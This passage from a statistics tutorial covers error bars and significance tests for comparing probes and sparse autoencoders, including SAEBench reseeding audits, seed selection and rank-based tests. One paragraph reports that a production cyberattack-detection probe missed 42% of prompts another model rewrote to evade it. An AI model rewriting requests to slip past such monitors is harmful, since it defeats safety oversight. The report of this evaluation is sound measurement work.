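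For language models that write their answers, Wang typically found that the randomness of the answers added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did, so averaging several answers per question made the comparison much more sensitive. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) use a stopping rule from Miller in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. They run 100 questions 10 times each, then choose a number of reruns, K, large enough that the average variance within a question, divided by K, is much smaller than the variance between questions. More reruns than that add little.

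In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has served once as the test set. Dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by √10 does not give a reliable standard error, because any two of the training sets share eight ninths of their examples. If the dataset is unrepresentative, all ten scores shift in the same direction, and the spread among them does not reflect that shift.

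If each of k fold scores has variance σ² and every two have correlation ρ, then

- true variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k
- naive estimate, on average = σ²(1 − ρ)/k

With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the naive estimate, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 1.45. One set of folds gives no way to estimate ρ. A common correction, due to Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio, sets it to the share of the data in each test fold, here 0.1. This is a convention and can be wrong for a particular dataset, but it is much safer than assuming zero. (Some Bayesian models build the same correlation into their likelihood.)

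Repeating the procedure with new random splits makes the problem worse. Ten repetitions produce 100 scores, and the naive standard error falls to 0.10 of their standard deviation. The corrected value is 0.35, because all 100 scores still come from the same examples. With enough data, it is simpler to set aside one test set, use cross-validation on the rest only to choose settings, and apply DeLong's test. The 113-task suite in SAEBench similarly uses cross-validation to choose its probes' regularisation strength and reports the score on test data.

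### Chanin's audit: reseeding the evaluation

Evaluating an SAE involves random steps, such as sampling texts and training probes. Chanin measured the resulting noise by running each SAEBench evaluation five times, with different seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. The SAE never changed, so any spread in the scores came from the evaluation.

From the standard deviation s of the five scores, Chanin derived a minimum reliable difference for two SAEs that each get a single run:

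1. Let σ be the true standard deviation of a score across seeds. If the two SAEs are equally good and their runs are independent, the difference between their scores has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2.
2. If σ were known, 95% of such differences would lie within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ.
3. Five runs give only an estimate s with four degrees of freedom, so the t-distribution's 2.776 replaces 1.96.
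4. The threshold is 2.776 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s.

The larger multiplier is a reasonable precaution, because five runs determine σ poorly. Its 95% interval stretches from 0.6s to 2.9s. The results include:

| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
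| Probing, 113 datasets, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, top 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, top 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The probing scores are accuracies, and k is the number of SAE features that a probe may use. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how well deleting features removes a misleading cue from a biased probe. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether deleting the features tied to one class damages only that class's probe. For TPP with the top 50 features, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score.

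At k = 1, the 113-dataset suite can detect differences about one-ninth the size of those the 5-dataset suite can detect. At k = 5, the advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.5. If every dataset contributed equal and independent noise, going from 5 to 113 would cut the noise by a factor of √(113/5), or 4.8, at both values of k, so the number of datasets cannot be the whole explanation. The advantage also depends on the SAE. For an SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, Chanin's standard deviations at k = 1 were 0.003 for both suites. At k = 5, they were 0.003 for the larger suite and 0.004 for the smaller.

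Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With S runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula is t × s × √(2/S), where t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. The appendix lists 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than the formula gives. Anyone using those figures would declare too many differences reliable.

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE, the part that turns features back into activations, and the SAE's score on the 5-dataset probing suite barely changed (0.857 versus 0.858). Probing doesn't use the decoder, so this suite cannot detect a broken one. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs on SCR with the top 10 features. When Chanin deleted the top 500 features, SCR and TPP scores both fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin therefore recommends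 against using SCR or TPP.

### Retraining the SAE

Reseeding an evaluation does not show the effect of retraining the SAE, which may change the features a great deal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starts. Of the 50 features that matter most to the model's predictions, 47 on average have no close match in another run. In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of the top 50 have a match, so the instability depends on the model. Different features can support equally good probes, so the effect of retraining on scores must be measured separately.

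Chanin measured this noise using four SAE variants, each trained with three seeds. The variants differ in a single setting, the kind of small change that researchers often want to evaluate with a benchmark. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin split the variation in scores into differences between variants, between training seeds of the same variant, and between snapshots taken during one training run. A metric clearly separated the variants if differences between them accounted for more than 20% of the total variation, because pure noise exceeded that share in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations.

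Only 7 of the 34 metrics passed. Four measure basic properties such as reconstruction error. The other three were the 113-dataset probing suite at k = 1 and at k = 5, and one score from RAVEL, which tests whether editing features changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The 113-dataset suite had shares of 27% at k = 1 and 25% at k = 5. The 5-dataset suite at k = 1 had a share of 5%, and training seeds accounted for 71%.

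Even this test may be slightly too lenient, because the simulations treated the nine snapshots from each run as independent, although they share a training seed. Counting each run once gives a standard F-test with 12 observations, in which the statistic must exceed 4.07 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Based on the published shares, the statistic is at most 2.9 for the RAVEL score and about 9 and 7 for the two probing metrics. Six of the seven scores therefore still pass.

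On nine of the 34 metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed. This proves little, because with four equally good variants and three seeds, it would happen by chance 38% of the time, or on about 13 metrics. Chanin makes the same point about chance and relies on the variance shares instead.

A small reseeding error supports a claim about one particular SAE, such as a released one that others will download, but researchers need several training runs of each SAE design to claim that one design is better than another.

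### Picking the best of 100 seeds

Some teams train many copies of a probe and keep the best. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation loss, and reported its test loss, a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. Selection reduced test loss by 0.008 on average across designs, but the median gain was only 0.003, and for one linear probe the chosen seed did slightly worse than the median seed.

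The team compared pairs of designs using a bootstrap over seeds. Each round drew 100 seeds with replacement from the 100 trained copies of each design, picked the drawn copy of each design with the lowest validation loss, and recorded which of the two had the lower test loss. The team's preferred design, which averages scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average, had the lower test loss in every round against the two linear baselines and in more than 99.6% of rounds against an attention probe.

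The preferred design won about half the rounds against the other top designs. It won 51% against a design found by AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, and 48% against a version of itself that pools differently at test time. That version beat the attention probe in somewhat more than 91% of rounds. This is below the usual 95% threshold, although the paper describes all the top methods as significantly better than every baseline.

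These frequencies estimate how often the first design would have the lower loss on the same test data if someone trained another 100 seeds of each design and selected on the same validation data. A value near 0.5 means that the results across seeds don't establish which design is better, but it doesn't show that the designs are equally good. Kramár and colleagues note that finding the single best would take more seeds or a larger evaluation set.

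The bootstrap also doesn't cover the choice of test prompts. The preferred probe missed 42% of 431 prompts that another model had rewritten to evade detection, and that figure has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The paper's error bars for language models do cover test sampling, but they leave out seeds because each model ran once with no sampling randomness. An appendix states this clearly, but readers who compare the bars in the same chart could easily miss it.

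The bootstrap also has less information than you might expect from 100 seeds. The copy with the lowest validation loss appears in 63% of resamples and is selected every time it appears. One of the best three copies is selected in 95% of resamples. Kramár and colleagues recognised this problem and smoothed the distribution when drawing their error bars, but smoothing cannot replace more runs. The same 100 seeds would give a much more reliable estimate for a best-of-10 rule.

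Selecting seeds by their test scores would inflate the results, just as selecting methods that way does. On public text-classification tasks, the seed with the best test AUC scored 0.011 higher than the median seed, averaged across designs.

### What to resample and what to report

The right error bar depends on what the claim holds fixed. The main choices are:

| Source of noise | What to vary | What to report |
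|---|---|---|
| Test examples | Use DeLong's test or a paired bootstrap; resample whole documents if examples share them | Standard error of the difference on each task, with class counts |
| Training sample | Draw new training sets and keep the test set fixed | Standard deviation across draws, and how much the draws overlap |
| Probe or evaluation seed | Retrain or rerun, using the same seeds for both methods where possible | Standard deviation, number of seeds and any selection rule |
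| SAE training seed | Train several SAEs of each design and rescore every task | The mean over tasks for each SAE separately |
| Choice of tasks | Resample tasks, keeping task families together | Standard error over tasks |

In practice, the analysis can proceed in this order.

1. Write down whether the claim concerns two particular trained probes, a training recipe or an SAE design. Particular probes need only the first row of the table. A recipe also needs new training samples and seeds, and an SAE design needs new SAEs. A claim about tasks in general needs the last row as well, and how many tasks are enough depends on how closely they are related.
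2. Save every prediction. Without the individual scores, nobody can compute the correlation between methods later.
3. Run a pilot with about five seeds on a few tasks of different sizes. If the variance across seeds is much smaller than the variance from test examples, one seed per task may be enough for the full run.
4. Repeat the entire selection procedure when the method includes one. For a best-of-10 rule, each repetition needs ten new copies and a new choice on validation data.
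5. Count replicates at the level of the claim. Three SAEs of one design, each scored on 113 tasks, provide three observations of the design's training noise, not 339.
6. Report each source separately before combining any. Variances add when the sources are independent, so a test-sampling error of 0.003 and a seed error of 0.002 combine to √(0.003² + 0.002²), or 0.0036. A bootstrap that varies seeds and test examples together already includes both, and adding them again would count the same noise twice.

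## Comparing two methods by wins, ranks and averages

Once each task has a reliable paired difference, the main remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Researchers usually handle it with the sign test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the paired t-test or the sign-flip permutation test. Each test uses one difference per task, however many seeds went into it, and assumes that the tasks are independent. The 12 tasks in the constructed table fall into 6 families, so the p-values below illustrate how the tests work, but a real analysis would need to correct them for related tasks.

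### The sign test

The sign test looks only at which method won each task. Its null hypothesis is that a win for A and a win for B are equally likely, so the number of wins should behave like the number of heads in n coin tosses. If w is the larger of the two win counts, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. (If the formula gives more than 1, p is 1.) In the constructed table, A wins 9 of 12 tasks. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 299 have nine or more heads, so p = 598/4,096 = 0.146. Ten wins would have given 0.039.

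The test makes no assumption about the sizes of the differences, but it needs many tasks. If A's true win rate were 75%, A would win at least ten of 12 tasks only 39% of the time.

With many tasks, the opposite problem appears, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. With 113 independent tasks, 68 wins (60%) give a two-sided p-value of about 0.04, whatever the size of the wins. Suppose A's true advantage is just 0.001 AUC on every task, and noise gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 0.004. A then has a 60% chance of winning each task, so its expected number of wins is about 68. Benavoli and colleagues argue that two classifiers are practically never exactly equal, so anyone who tests enough data can reject the null hypothesis, however small the difference.

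### Ties and wins that are pure noise

In Demšar's comparison of two versions of C4.5, the tuned version has 10 wins, 2 losses and 2 ties. Dropping the ties leaves 10 wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.039. Demšar prefers to split ties evenly because they support the null hypothesis. This gives 11 wins out of 14, which he calls significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057. The result is significant only in a one-sided test.

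The choice between splitting and dropping ties matters more when most tasks are ties, as 99 of the 113 were in the toolkit comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues. Even if the SAE probes had won all 14 of the other tasks, splitting the ties would have given a p-value of 0.22, while dropping them would have given 0.0001. Dropping ties fits the null hypothesis, because it tests whether wins outnumber losses when the methods differ. But it doesn't measure how often they differ, so a paper should always report the number of ties.

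Noise also decides the winner when A and B are truly equal on a task, and it often makes a slightly better method lose. This pulls the observed win rate towards 50%. In the constructed table, A leads on the two emotion tasks by only 0.002 and 0.001. If B had won both, A would have had 7 wins and a p-value of 0.77.

Some researchers respond by counting only wins that are significant on their own. Demšar found such counts in 4% to 16% of the relevant papers at a major machine-learning conference each year from 1999 to 2003. If within-task noise has a standard deviation of 0.006, a difference in the constructed table must exceed about 0.012 to be significant. None of A's nine wins is that large, but two of B's three are, so A's 9–3 lead becomes a 0–2 deficit. Demšar objects that many small wins can together be strong evidence. If A beat B on all of 1,000 independent datasets, luck would be a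 very poor explanation, even if no single win were significant.

### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon test adds some information about size. It works as follows.

1. Rank the differences by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. Give equal differences the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of A's wins to get R₊, and the ranks of its losses to get R₋.
3. Take the smaller sum, T, and find how often random signs on the ranks would produce a sum at least as far from the expected value.

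For larger numbers of tasks, researchers compare

z = [T − n(n + 1)/4] / √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24]

with the normal distribution. In the constructed table, A's nine wins are also the nine smallest differences, so R₊ = 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. The three losses have ranks 10, 11 and 12, and R₋ = 33. Two equal methods would average 39 each. The exact p-value is 0.68, and the normal approximation with a continuity correction gives 0.67.

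The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric around zero, so that a gain of any given size is as likely as an equal loss. The test applies to the mean or median of the differences only if they are symmetric around some value, which is then both their mean and their median. More generally, the test concerns the pseudomedian, which is the median of the averages formed by pairing every task with itself and with every other task and averaging the two differences. The constructed table gives 78 such averages, and 45 of them are positive, which matches R₊, as it always does when there are no ties. The pseudomedian here is +0.0028, while the differences have a median of +0.0035 and a mean of −0.0006.

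Most software drops zero differences, while Demšar splits their ranks between the two sums. He also warns against rounding scores to one or two decimals, because the resulting ties make the test less sensitive.

### The paired t-test

The t-test compares the mean difference, d̄, with its standard error:

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference over the population of tasks is zero. The result follows a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is only an estimate. (The ratio d̄/s is a standardised effect size, so t grows with the number of tasks even if the effect stays the same.)

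In the constructed table, d̄ = −0.00058 and s = 0.0114, which gives a standard error of 0.0033 and t = −0.18. With 11 degrees of freedom, p is 0.86. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.201 standard errors, or −0.0078 to +0.0066. The interval is more useful than the p-value because it shows that the results on the 12 tasks are compatible with an average advantage of more than 0.006 for either method. The results therefore don't establish that the methods are equally good.

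In practice, the t-test needs only the mean difference to be approximately normally distributed, although textbooks often say that the data must be normal. Normal differences make the test exact, but the means of large samples are usually close to normal even if the individual differences are not. The test is least reliable when there are few tasks and the differences are very skewed, as in the constructed table.

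### The sign-flip permutation test

A sign-flip test keeps the mean as its statistic but doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the differences are symmetric around zero, each one could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test recomputes the mean for every possible pattern of signs and finds the share of patterns that give a result at least as extreme:

p = (number of sign patterns with |mean| ≥ |d̄|) / 2ⁿ

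*Multiple testing* (2026) explains the test with Charles Darwin's measurements of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised maize, which the statistician Ronald Fisher used to introduce the test in 1935. For six of Darwin's pairs of plants, 44 of the 64 possible sign patterns give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total, so p is 0.69.

The constructed table has 4,096 sign patterns, and 3,708 of them give a mean at least as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.91. This is higher than the t-test's 0.86 because of the grammar task. That task always moves the total up or down by 0.030, so totals very close to zero are rarer than a normal distribution implies.

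Computers can list every pattern for small tables and sample patterns at random for larger ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) lists all patterns for up to 20 tasks and draws 100,000 at random for 36 tasks. When patterns are drawn at random, the observed one should be counted too, which adds 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability paper that uses sign-flip tests throughout, explains that a test could otherwise report p = 0, which no finite number of draws can justify. With 10,000 draws, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

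Very small tables have a higher minimum p-value. The observed pattern of signs and its mirror image always count, so with n tasks p cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ. The sign test and the Wilcoxon test have the same limit. For five tasks it is 0.0625, so none of these tests can reach 0.05. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports mean differences over four tasks, for which the limit is 0.125. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) presents this conservatism as an advantage and recommends claiming an improvement only if a sign-flip test gives p below 0.05 and a bootstrap interval lies entirely above zero.

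Skewed differences violate the sign-flipping test's symmetry assumption, but this matters less as the number of tasks grows. Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, prove that the test is valid in small samples if the differences are symmetric. In large samples it remains valid as a test of the mean even if the differences are very skewed.

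### One very bad task

The grammar task affects the four tests differently. The table below gives their p-values when that task is left out, when A loses it by 0.030 as before, and when A loses it by 0.300.

| Grammar difference (constructed data) | Mean | Sign test | Wilcoxon | t-test | Sign-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | +0.0021 | 0.065 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| −0.030 | −0.0006 | 0.146 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
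| −0.300 | −0.0231 | 0.146 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.84 |

The sign test counts the grammar task as one loss, however large the difference. In the Wilcoxon test, the grammar task has the largest difference in both cases, so its rank is 12 and increasing the difference tenfold does not change the result.

The mean has no such limit, and a loss of 0.300 makes it strongly favour B. But the t-test still gives a p-value of 0.38, because the same loss also inflates the standard error. As one loss grows, the mean and its standard error grow in proportion and t approaches −1, so a single disastrous task can never make the t-test significant on its own. This is reasonable for a claim about the population, since one task is weak evidence of how common disasters are, but an engineer who has to run that task should still worry about it.

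### Demšar's case for ranks

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test over the t-test for comparing two classifiers, for three reasons. Differences on unrelated datasets may not be comparable in size. With fewer than about 30 datasets, the mean difference can't be assumed to be normally distributed, and there is too little data for normality tests to detect a problem. Outliers also inflate the t-test's standard error and can hide a real difference. The Wilcoxon test still gives more weight to larger differences, but limits the influence of any single one. He considers the sign test safe but too weak to be generally useful.

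He supported this with experiments on seven classifiers and 40 real datasets. For each pair of classifiers, he drew 1,000 collections of ten datasets, ran the tests on each collection, and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. He could also weight the draw towards datasets that favoured one classifier, to imitate a researcher who picks problems that suit a new method. With the weighting used below, a dataset where the favoured classifier led by 0.10 in accuracy was about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as one where it trailed by 0.10.

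| Comparison | t-test | Wilcoxon | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 and C4.5 with one tuned setting | 154 | 521 | 157 |
| C4.5 and naive Bayes | 178 | 662 | 171 |
| Another decision tree and k-nearest neighbours | 592 | 920 | 486 |
| Naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours | 2 | 102 | 1 |

(Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the input features as independent within each class.)

The Wilcoxon test rejected the null hypothesis far more often than the t-test, and Demšar takes this as a sign that real benchmark data violate the t-test's assumptions. That is plausible, because rank tests detect differences better when the data are symmetric with occasional extreme values. But a test can also reject more often because it produces more false positives or tests a different hypothesis. Demšar deliberately didn't measure error rates, because the correct answer depends on which kind of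 difference the researcher cares about. So the experiments show that the choice of test greatly affects the results, but they don't show that Wilcoxon's extra rejections were correct.

His advice became standard in parts of machine learning. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of datasets, presents the t-test as a test of means and the Wilcoxon test as a test of medians, and advises using Wilcoxon "to satisfy reviewers".

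### What happens without symmetry

The strongest reply comes from information retrieval, where researchers compare search systems over many queries. In *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, Urbano (2026) simulated differences with a true mean of zero and varying skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for symmetric data. A sound test of the mean should reject the null hypothesis about 5% of the time.

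| Skewness | Number of differences | t-test rejects | Wilcoxon rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5.1% | 15.6% |
| 1.5 | 50 | 5.8% | 14.1% |
| 1.5 | 500 | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 50 | 7.5% | 31.6% |

When the differences are skewed, more data improve the t-test but make the Wilcoxon test worse, because with enough data the Wilcoxon test detects the asymmetry itself. Heavy tails without skewness did not harm either test in this way when there were at least 50 differences. Urbano based the skewness levels on 53,703 comparisons of real search systems, about half of which had a skewness of at least 0.5. The constructed table has a skewness of −1.6, although 12 tasks give only a rough estimate.

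The t-test and the Wilcoxon test can give very different results on the same data. Suppose, as an invented example, that A beats B by 0.005 on 96 tasks and loses by 0.030 on 16. The gains and losses both total 0.480, so the mean difference is zero and the t-test gives p = 1. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value below 0.00001 in A's favour. This result correctly indicates that A usually wins, but it would be wrong to read it as showing that A has the higher mean.

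Comparisons of probes are likely to have this kind of asymmetry, because baselines that already score close to 1 leave little room for gains.

Other simulations in information retrieval, by Javier Parapar and colleagues, favoured the Wilcoxon test. Urbano points out that when the null hypothesis was true, they generated both systems' scores from the same model, which guarantees that the test's symmetry assumption holds. Urbano also reviewed 25 statistics textbooks and found that someone relying on a single book would have roughly a 50% chance of not seeing this assumption mentioned, which may explain why it is easy to miss.

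Urbano's argument is convincing for claims about the mean, so the Wilcoxon test should not be the default for them. The test is still useful, though. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* sensibly uses it to check whether the conclusions of its sign-flip tests hold under different assumptions. If the two tests give conflicting results, researchers should plot the differences and look for skewness before deciding which result to believe.

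### AUCs close to 1

Ranking differences still requires comparing their sizes across tasks. *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* repeats a warning that a step from 4 to 5 on a pain scale may not mean the same as a step from 8 to 9. Similarly, raising a probe's AUC from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order, while raising it from 0.600 to 0.605 removes about 1% of them. The t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign-flip test all treat these two gains as equal.

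Demšar discusses dividing each difference by the average of the two scores, which made the t-test slightly less likely to reject the null hypothesis in his experiments. For AUC, this adjustment makes the gain near 1 smaller (0.5%) than the gain near 0.6 (0.8%), when it should be larger.

The log-odds of the AUC, log(AUC/(1 − AUC)), stretch the scale near 1. On this scale the gain from 0.990 to 0.995 is 0.70, and the gain from 0.600 to 0.605 is 0.02. Suppose the constructed table had code scores of 0.999 for A and 0.990 for B, and grammar scores of 0.620 for A and 0.650 for B. A's lead on code would become +2.31 and its loss on grammar −0.13. The grammar difference, which was the largest in the original table, would now be much smaller than the code difference. The Wilcoxon ranks and the mean could both change substantially, but the sign test would give the same result because the transformation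 never changes which score is higher.

A perfect AUC has infinite log-odds, so researchers must cap it. One option is to treat the probe as having misordered half a pair. With 100 balanced test examples, a perfect score is then 1.6 higher than a score of 0.999 on the log-odds scale. With 1,945 examples, the gap is 7.5. A few perfect scores can therefore dominate the mean, and their influence depends partly on the size of the test set. Scores also become noisier on this scale as they approach 1.

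Raw AUC is the better default when a difference of 0.001 in AUC has the same practical value on every task. Log-odds are better when the proportion of remaining errors matters, for instance in a monitor that must rank rare dangerous messages above millions of harmless ones. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results and report the other as a check.

### Matching the test to the claim

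The right test depends on which meaning of "A beats B" a paper has chosen.

| Claim | Procedure | Result for the constructed table |
|---|---|---|
| A has the higher mean on exactly these tasks | Combine the within-task errors; none of the four tests does this | −0.0006, with a standard error of 0.0017 if within-task noise is 0.006 |
| A has the higher mean over a population of tasks | Paired t-test and its interval, with a sign-flip test as a check | −0.0078 to +0.0066; p = 0.86 and 0.91 |
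| A wins on most tasks | Sign test and an exact interval for the win rate | 9 of 12, interval 43% to 95%; p = 0.146 |
| The average of two randomly chosen tasks usually favours A | Wilcoxon test and the pseudomedian | +0.0028; p = 0.68 |
| A will probably win on the next task | A predictive probability; none of the four tests gives one | 71%, under the simple model used earlier |
| A adds value to a toolkit | t-test on the toolkit's test scores with and without A | Requires validation scores, which the table lacks |

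Researchers who run all four tests and report only the smallest p-value will get false positives more than 5% of the time, even if each test is valid on its own. It is better to name one main test in advance and publish the differences for every task, so that readers interested in a different claim can run another test.

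## Ranking several methods at once

Papers on probes often compare six or more methods at once. Six methods form 15 pairs, and 15 separate tests are hard to summarise. Demšar recommends replacing the scores with ranks, testing whether the methods' average ranks differ, and then looking for the pairs that differ. This procedure is easy to run and its results are easy to plot, but the result for any two methods can depend on which other methods are included.

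### The Friedman test

For k methods on n tasks, the Friedman test works as follows.

1. Within each task, rank the methods from 1 for the best to k for the worst. Give tied methods the average of their ranks.
2. Average each method's ranks over the tasks to get R_1, …, R_k.
3. Compute the statistic below and compare it with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

χ² = [12n / (k(k + 1))] × [R_1² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4]

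Under the null hypothesis, all the methods are equivalent, so every average rank should be close to (k + 1)/2 and the second bracket should be close to zero.

Demšar's example has four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. The untuned version has an average rank of 3.143, compared with 2.000 when one setting is tuned, 2.893 when another is tuned, and 1.964 when both are. The Friedman statistic is 8.4 × (26.105 − 25) = 9.28, with a p-value of 0.026.

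Ronald Iman and James Davenport showed in 1980 that this version of the test is too conservative, so it misses real differences. Their correction converts the statistic to

F = (n − 1)χ² / (n(k − 1) − χ²)

and compares it with an F-distribution with k − 1 and (k − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom. In the example, F = 13 × 9.28/(42 − 9.28) = 3.69. This exceeds the critical value of 2.85, and the p-value falls to about 0.02.

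The chi-squared approximation can also make p-values too small. With two methods, the Friedman test is an approximate sign test. For the constructed table of twelve tasks, it gives χ² = 3.0 and p = 0.083, while the exact sign test gave p = 0.146. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* (Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues, 2017) provides exact calculations for the difference between two methods' rank sums, because the usual approximations are inaccurate for the extreme differences that matter most.

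### The critical difference

A significant Friedman result shows only that some methods differ. To find out which, the Nemenyi test compares the gap between two average ranks with a critical difference:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6n))

The square root is the standard error of the gap if every order of the methods is equally likely on every task. The multiplier q corrects for the number of pairs being compared. At the 0.05 level, q is 1.960 for two methods, 2.569 for four, 2.850 for six and 3.164 for ten.

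For 6 methods on 113 tasks, CD = 2.850 × √(42/678) = 0.71. The critical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many:

| Tasks | Critical difference for 6 methods, in ranks |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.18 |
| 30 | 1.38 |
| 46 | 1.11 |
| 113 | 0.71 |
| 452 | 0.35 |

Comparisons on a small number of datasets rarely separate similar methods. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven ways of explaining AI predictions in words on six datasets. The critical difference is 3.68, so the average ranks of two methods must differ by at least that much to be significantly different, and the largest possible gap is 6.

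The follow-up test can find no significant differences even after a significant Friedman test. In Demšar's example, the critical difference is 1.25, but the largest gap in average rank between two versions of C4.5 is 1.18. The only safe conclusion is that some versions differ. Researchers who decide in advance to compare every method with a single control, such as the plain program, need fewer comparisons. This lowers the critical difference to 1.17, and the version with both settings tuned is significantly better than the plain one.

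A critical difference diagram shows these results on one line. Each method is plotted at its average rank, usually with the best on the right, and thick bars join methods that do not differ significantly. A bar does not show that the methods are equally good. When a method lies under two bars, Demšar warns against concluding that it belongs to both groups, because the data are insufficient to tell where it belongs. Many recent diagrams keep the average ranks but base the bars on Wilcoxon tests, so readers need to check the caption before comparing a gap with a critical difference.

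### How other methods change the result

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, object that the Nemenyi test's result for methods A and B depends on which other methods are included in the comparison. A constructed example with 40 tasks illustrates this dependence.

| Constructed tasks | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
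| 20 tasks | A | C | D | B |
| 20 tasks | B | A | C | D |

A beats B on 20 tasks, and B beats A on the other 20. But A's average rank is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and B's is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. This difference of 1 exceeds the critical difference of 0.74 for four methods on 40 tasks, so A is significantly better than B under the Nemenyi test. If we remove C and D, A and B both have an average rank of 1.5, even though their scores haven't changed.

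A short formula shows where the gap comes from. Let w(X, Y) be the share of tasks on which X beats Y, counting ties as half. Then

R_B − R_A = [w(A, B) − w(B, A)] + the sum over every other method C of [w(A, C) − w(B, C)]

In the constructed case, the first bracket is zero, so the whole gap of 1.0 comes from comparisons with C and D. A beats C on every task and B beats C on half of them, which adds 0.5 to the gap, and the comparison with D adds another 0.5. The gap reflects that A never finishes below second place and B is often last, but it doesn't show that A usually scores higher than B.

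Including other methods in the ranking can also hide a real difference between two methods. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili simulated 20 datasets on which B was usually better than A, and three other methods were far better than both. The sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, but the average-rank test detected it only 4.6% of the time. Adding the three strong methods left the rank gap between A and B almost unchanged but made its assumed standard error √5 times as large, so B had to beat A on all 20 datasets for the average-rank test to find a significant difference.

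The same thing happens in larger collections. Suppose A and B always finish next to each other among 6 methods on 113 tasks. A must then beat B on 97 tasks to pass the Nemenyi threshold. With a sign test, about 73 wins would be enough, even after a simple correction for the 15 pairs of methods.

The problem also appears with real classifiers. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili compared hidden naive Bayes with ordinary naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time ranking them alongside two of five other classifiers. The difference between the two was significant for seven of the ten possible pairs of added classifiers. A Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the scores of the two methods being compared.

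A more serious problem is that the threshold assumes every order of the methods is equally likely, but researchers run the follow-up test because the Friedman test has rejected that assumption. If one method differs and the others are equivalent, the procedure does not guarantee a familywise error rate below 5% among the equivalent methods.

### Near-copies of one method

In the constructed case, C and D could be weaker versions of A that lose to A on every task but beat B whenever A does. Adding more such versions widens the gap in average rank between A and B. With three in total, A would rank significantly better than B even if B won 24 of the 40 tasks, because their average ranks would be 1.6 and 2.6, with a critical difference of 0.96.

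Adding versions of A that are about as good as A favours neither method on average if A and B win equally often. If B wins more often, each added version increases B's lead in average rank, but it also raises the critical difference. For example, if B wins on 60% of 113 tasks, it leads A by 0.20 ranks, just above the critical difference of 0.18. Adding two equally good versions of A doubles the lead to 0.40 but raises the critical difference to 0.44, so the result is no longer significant.

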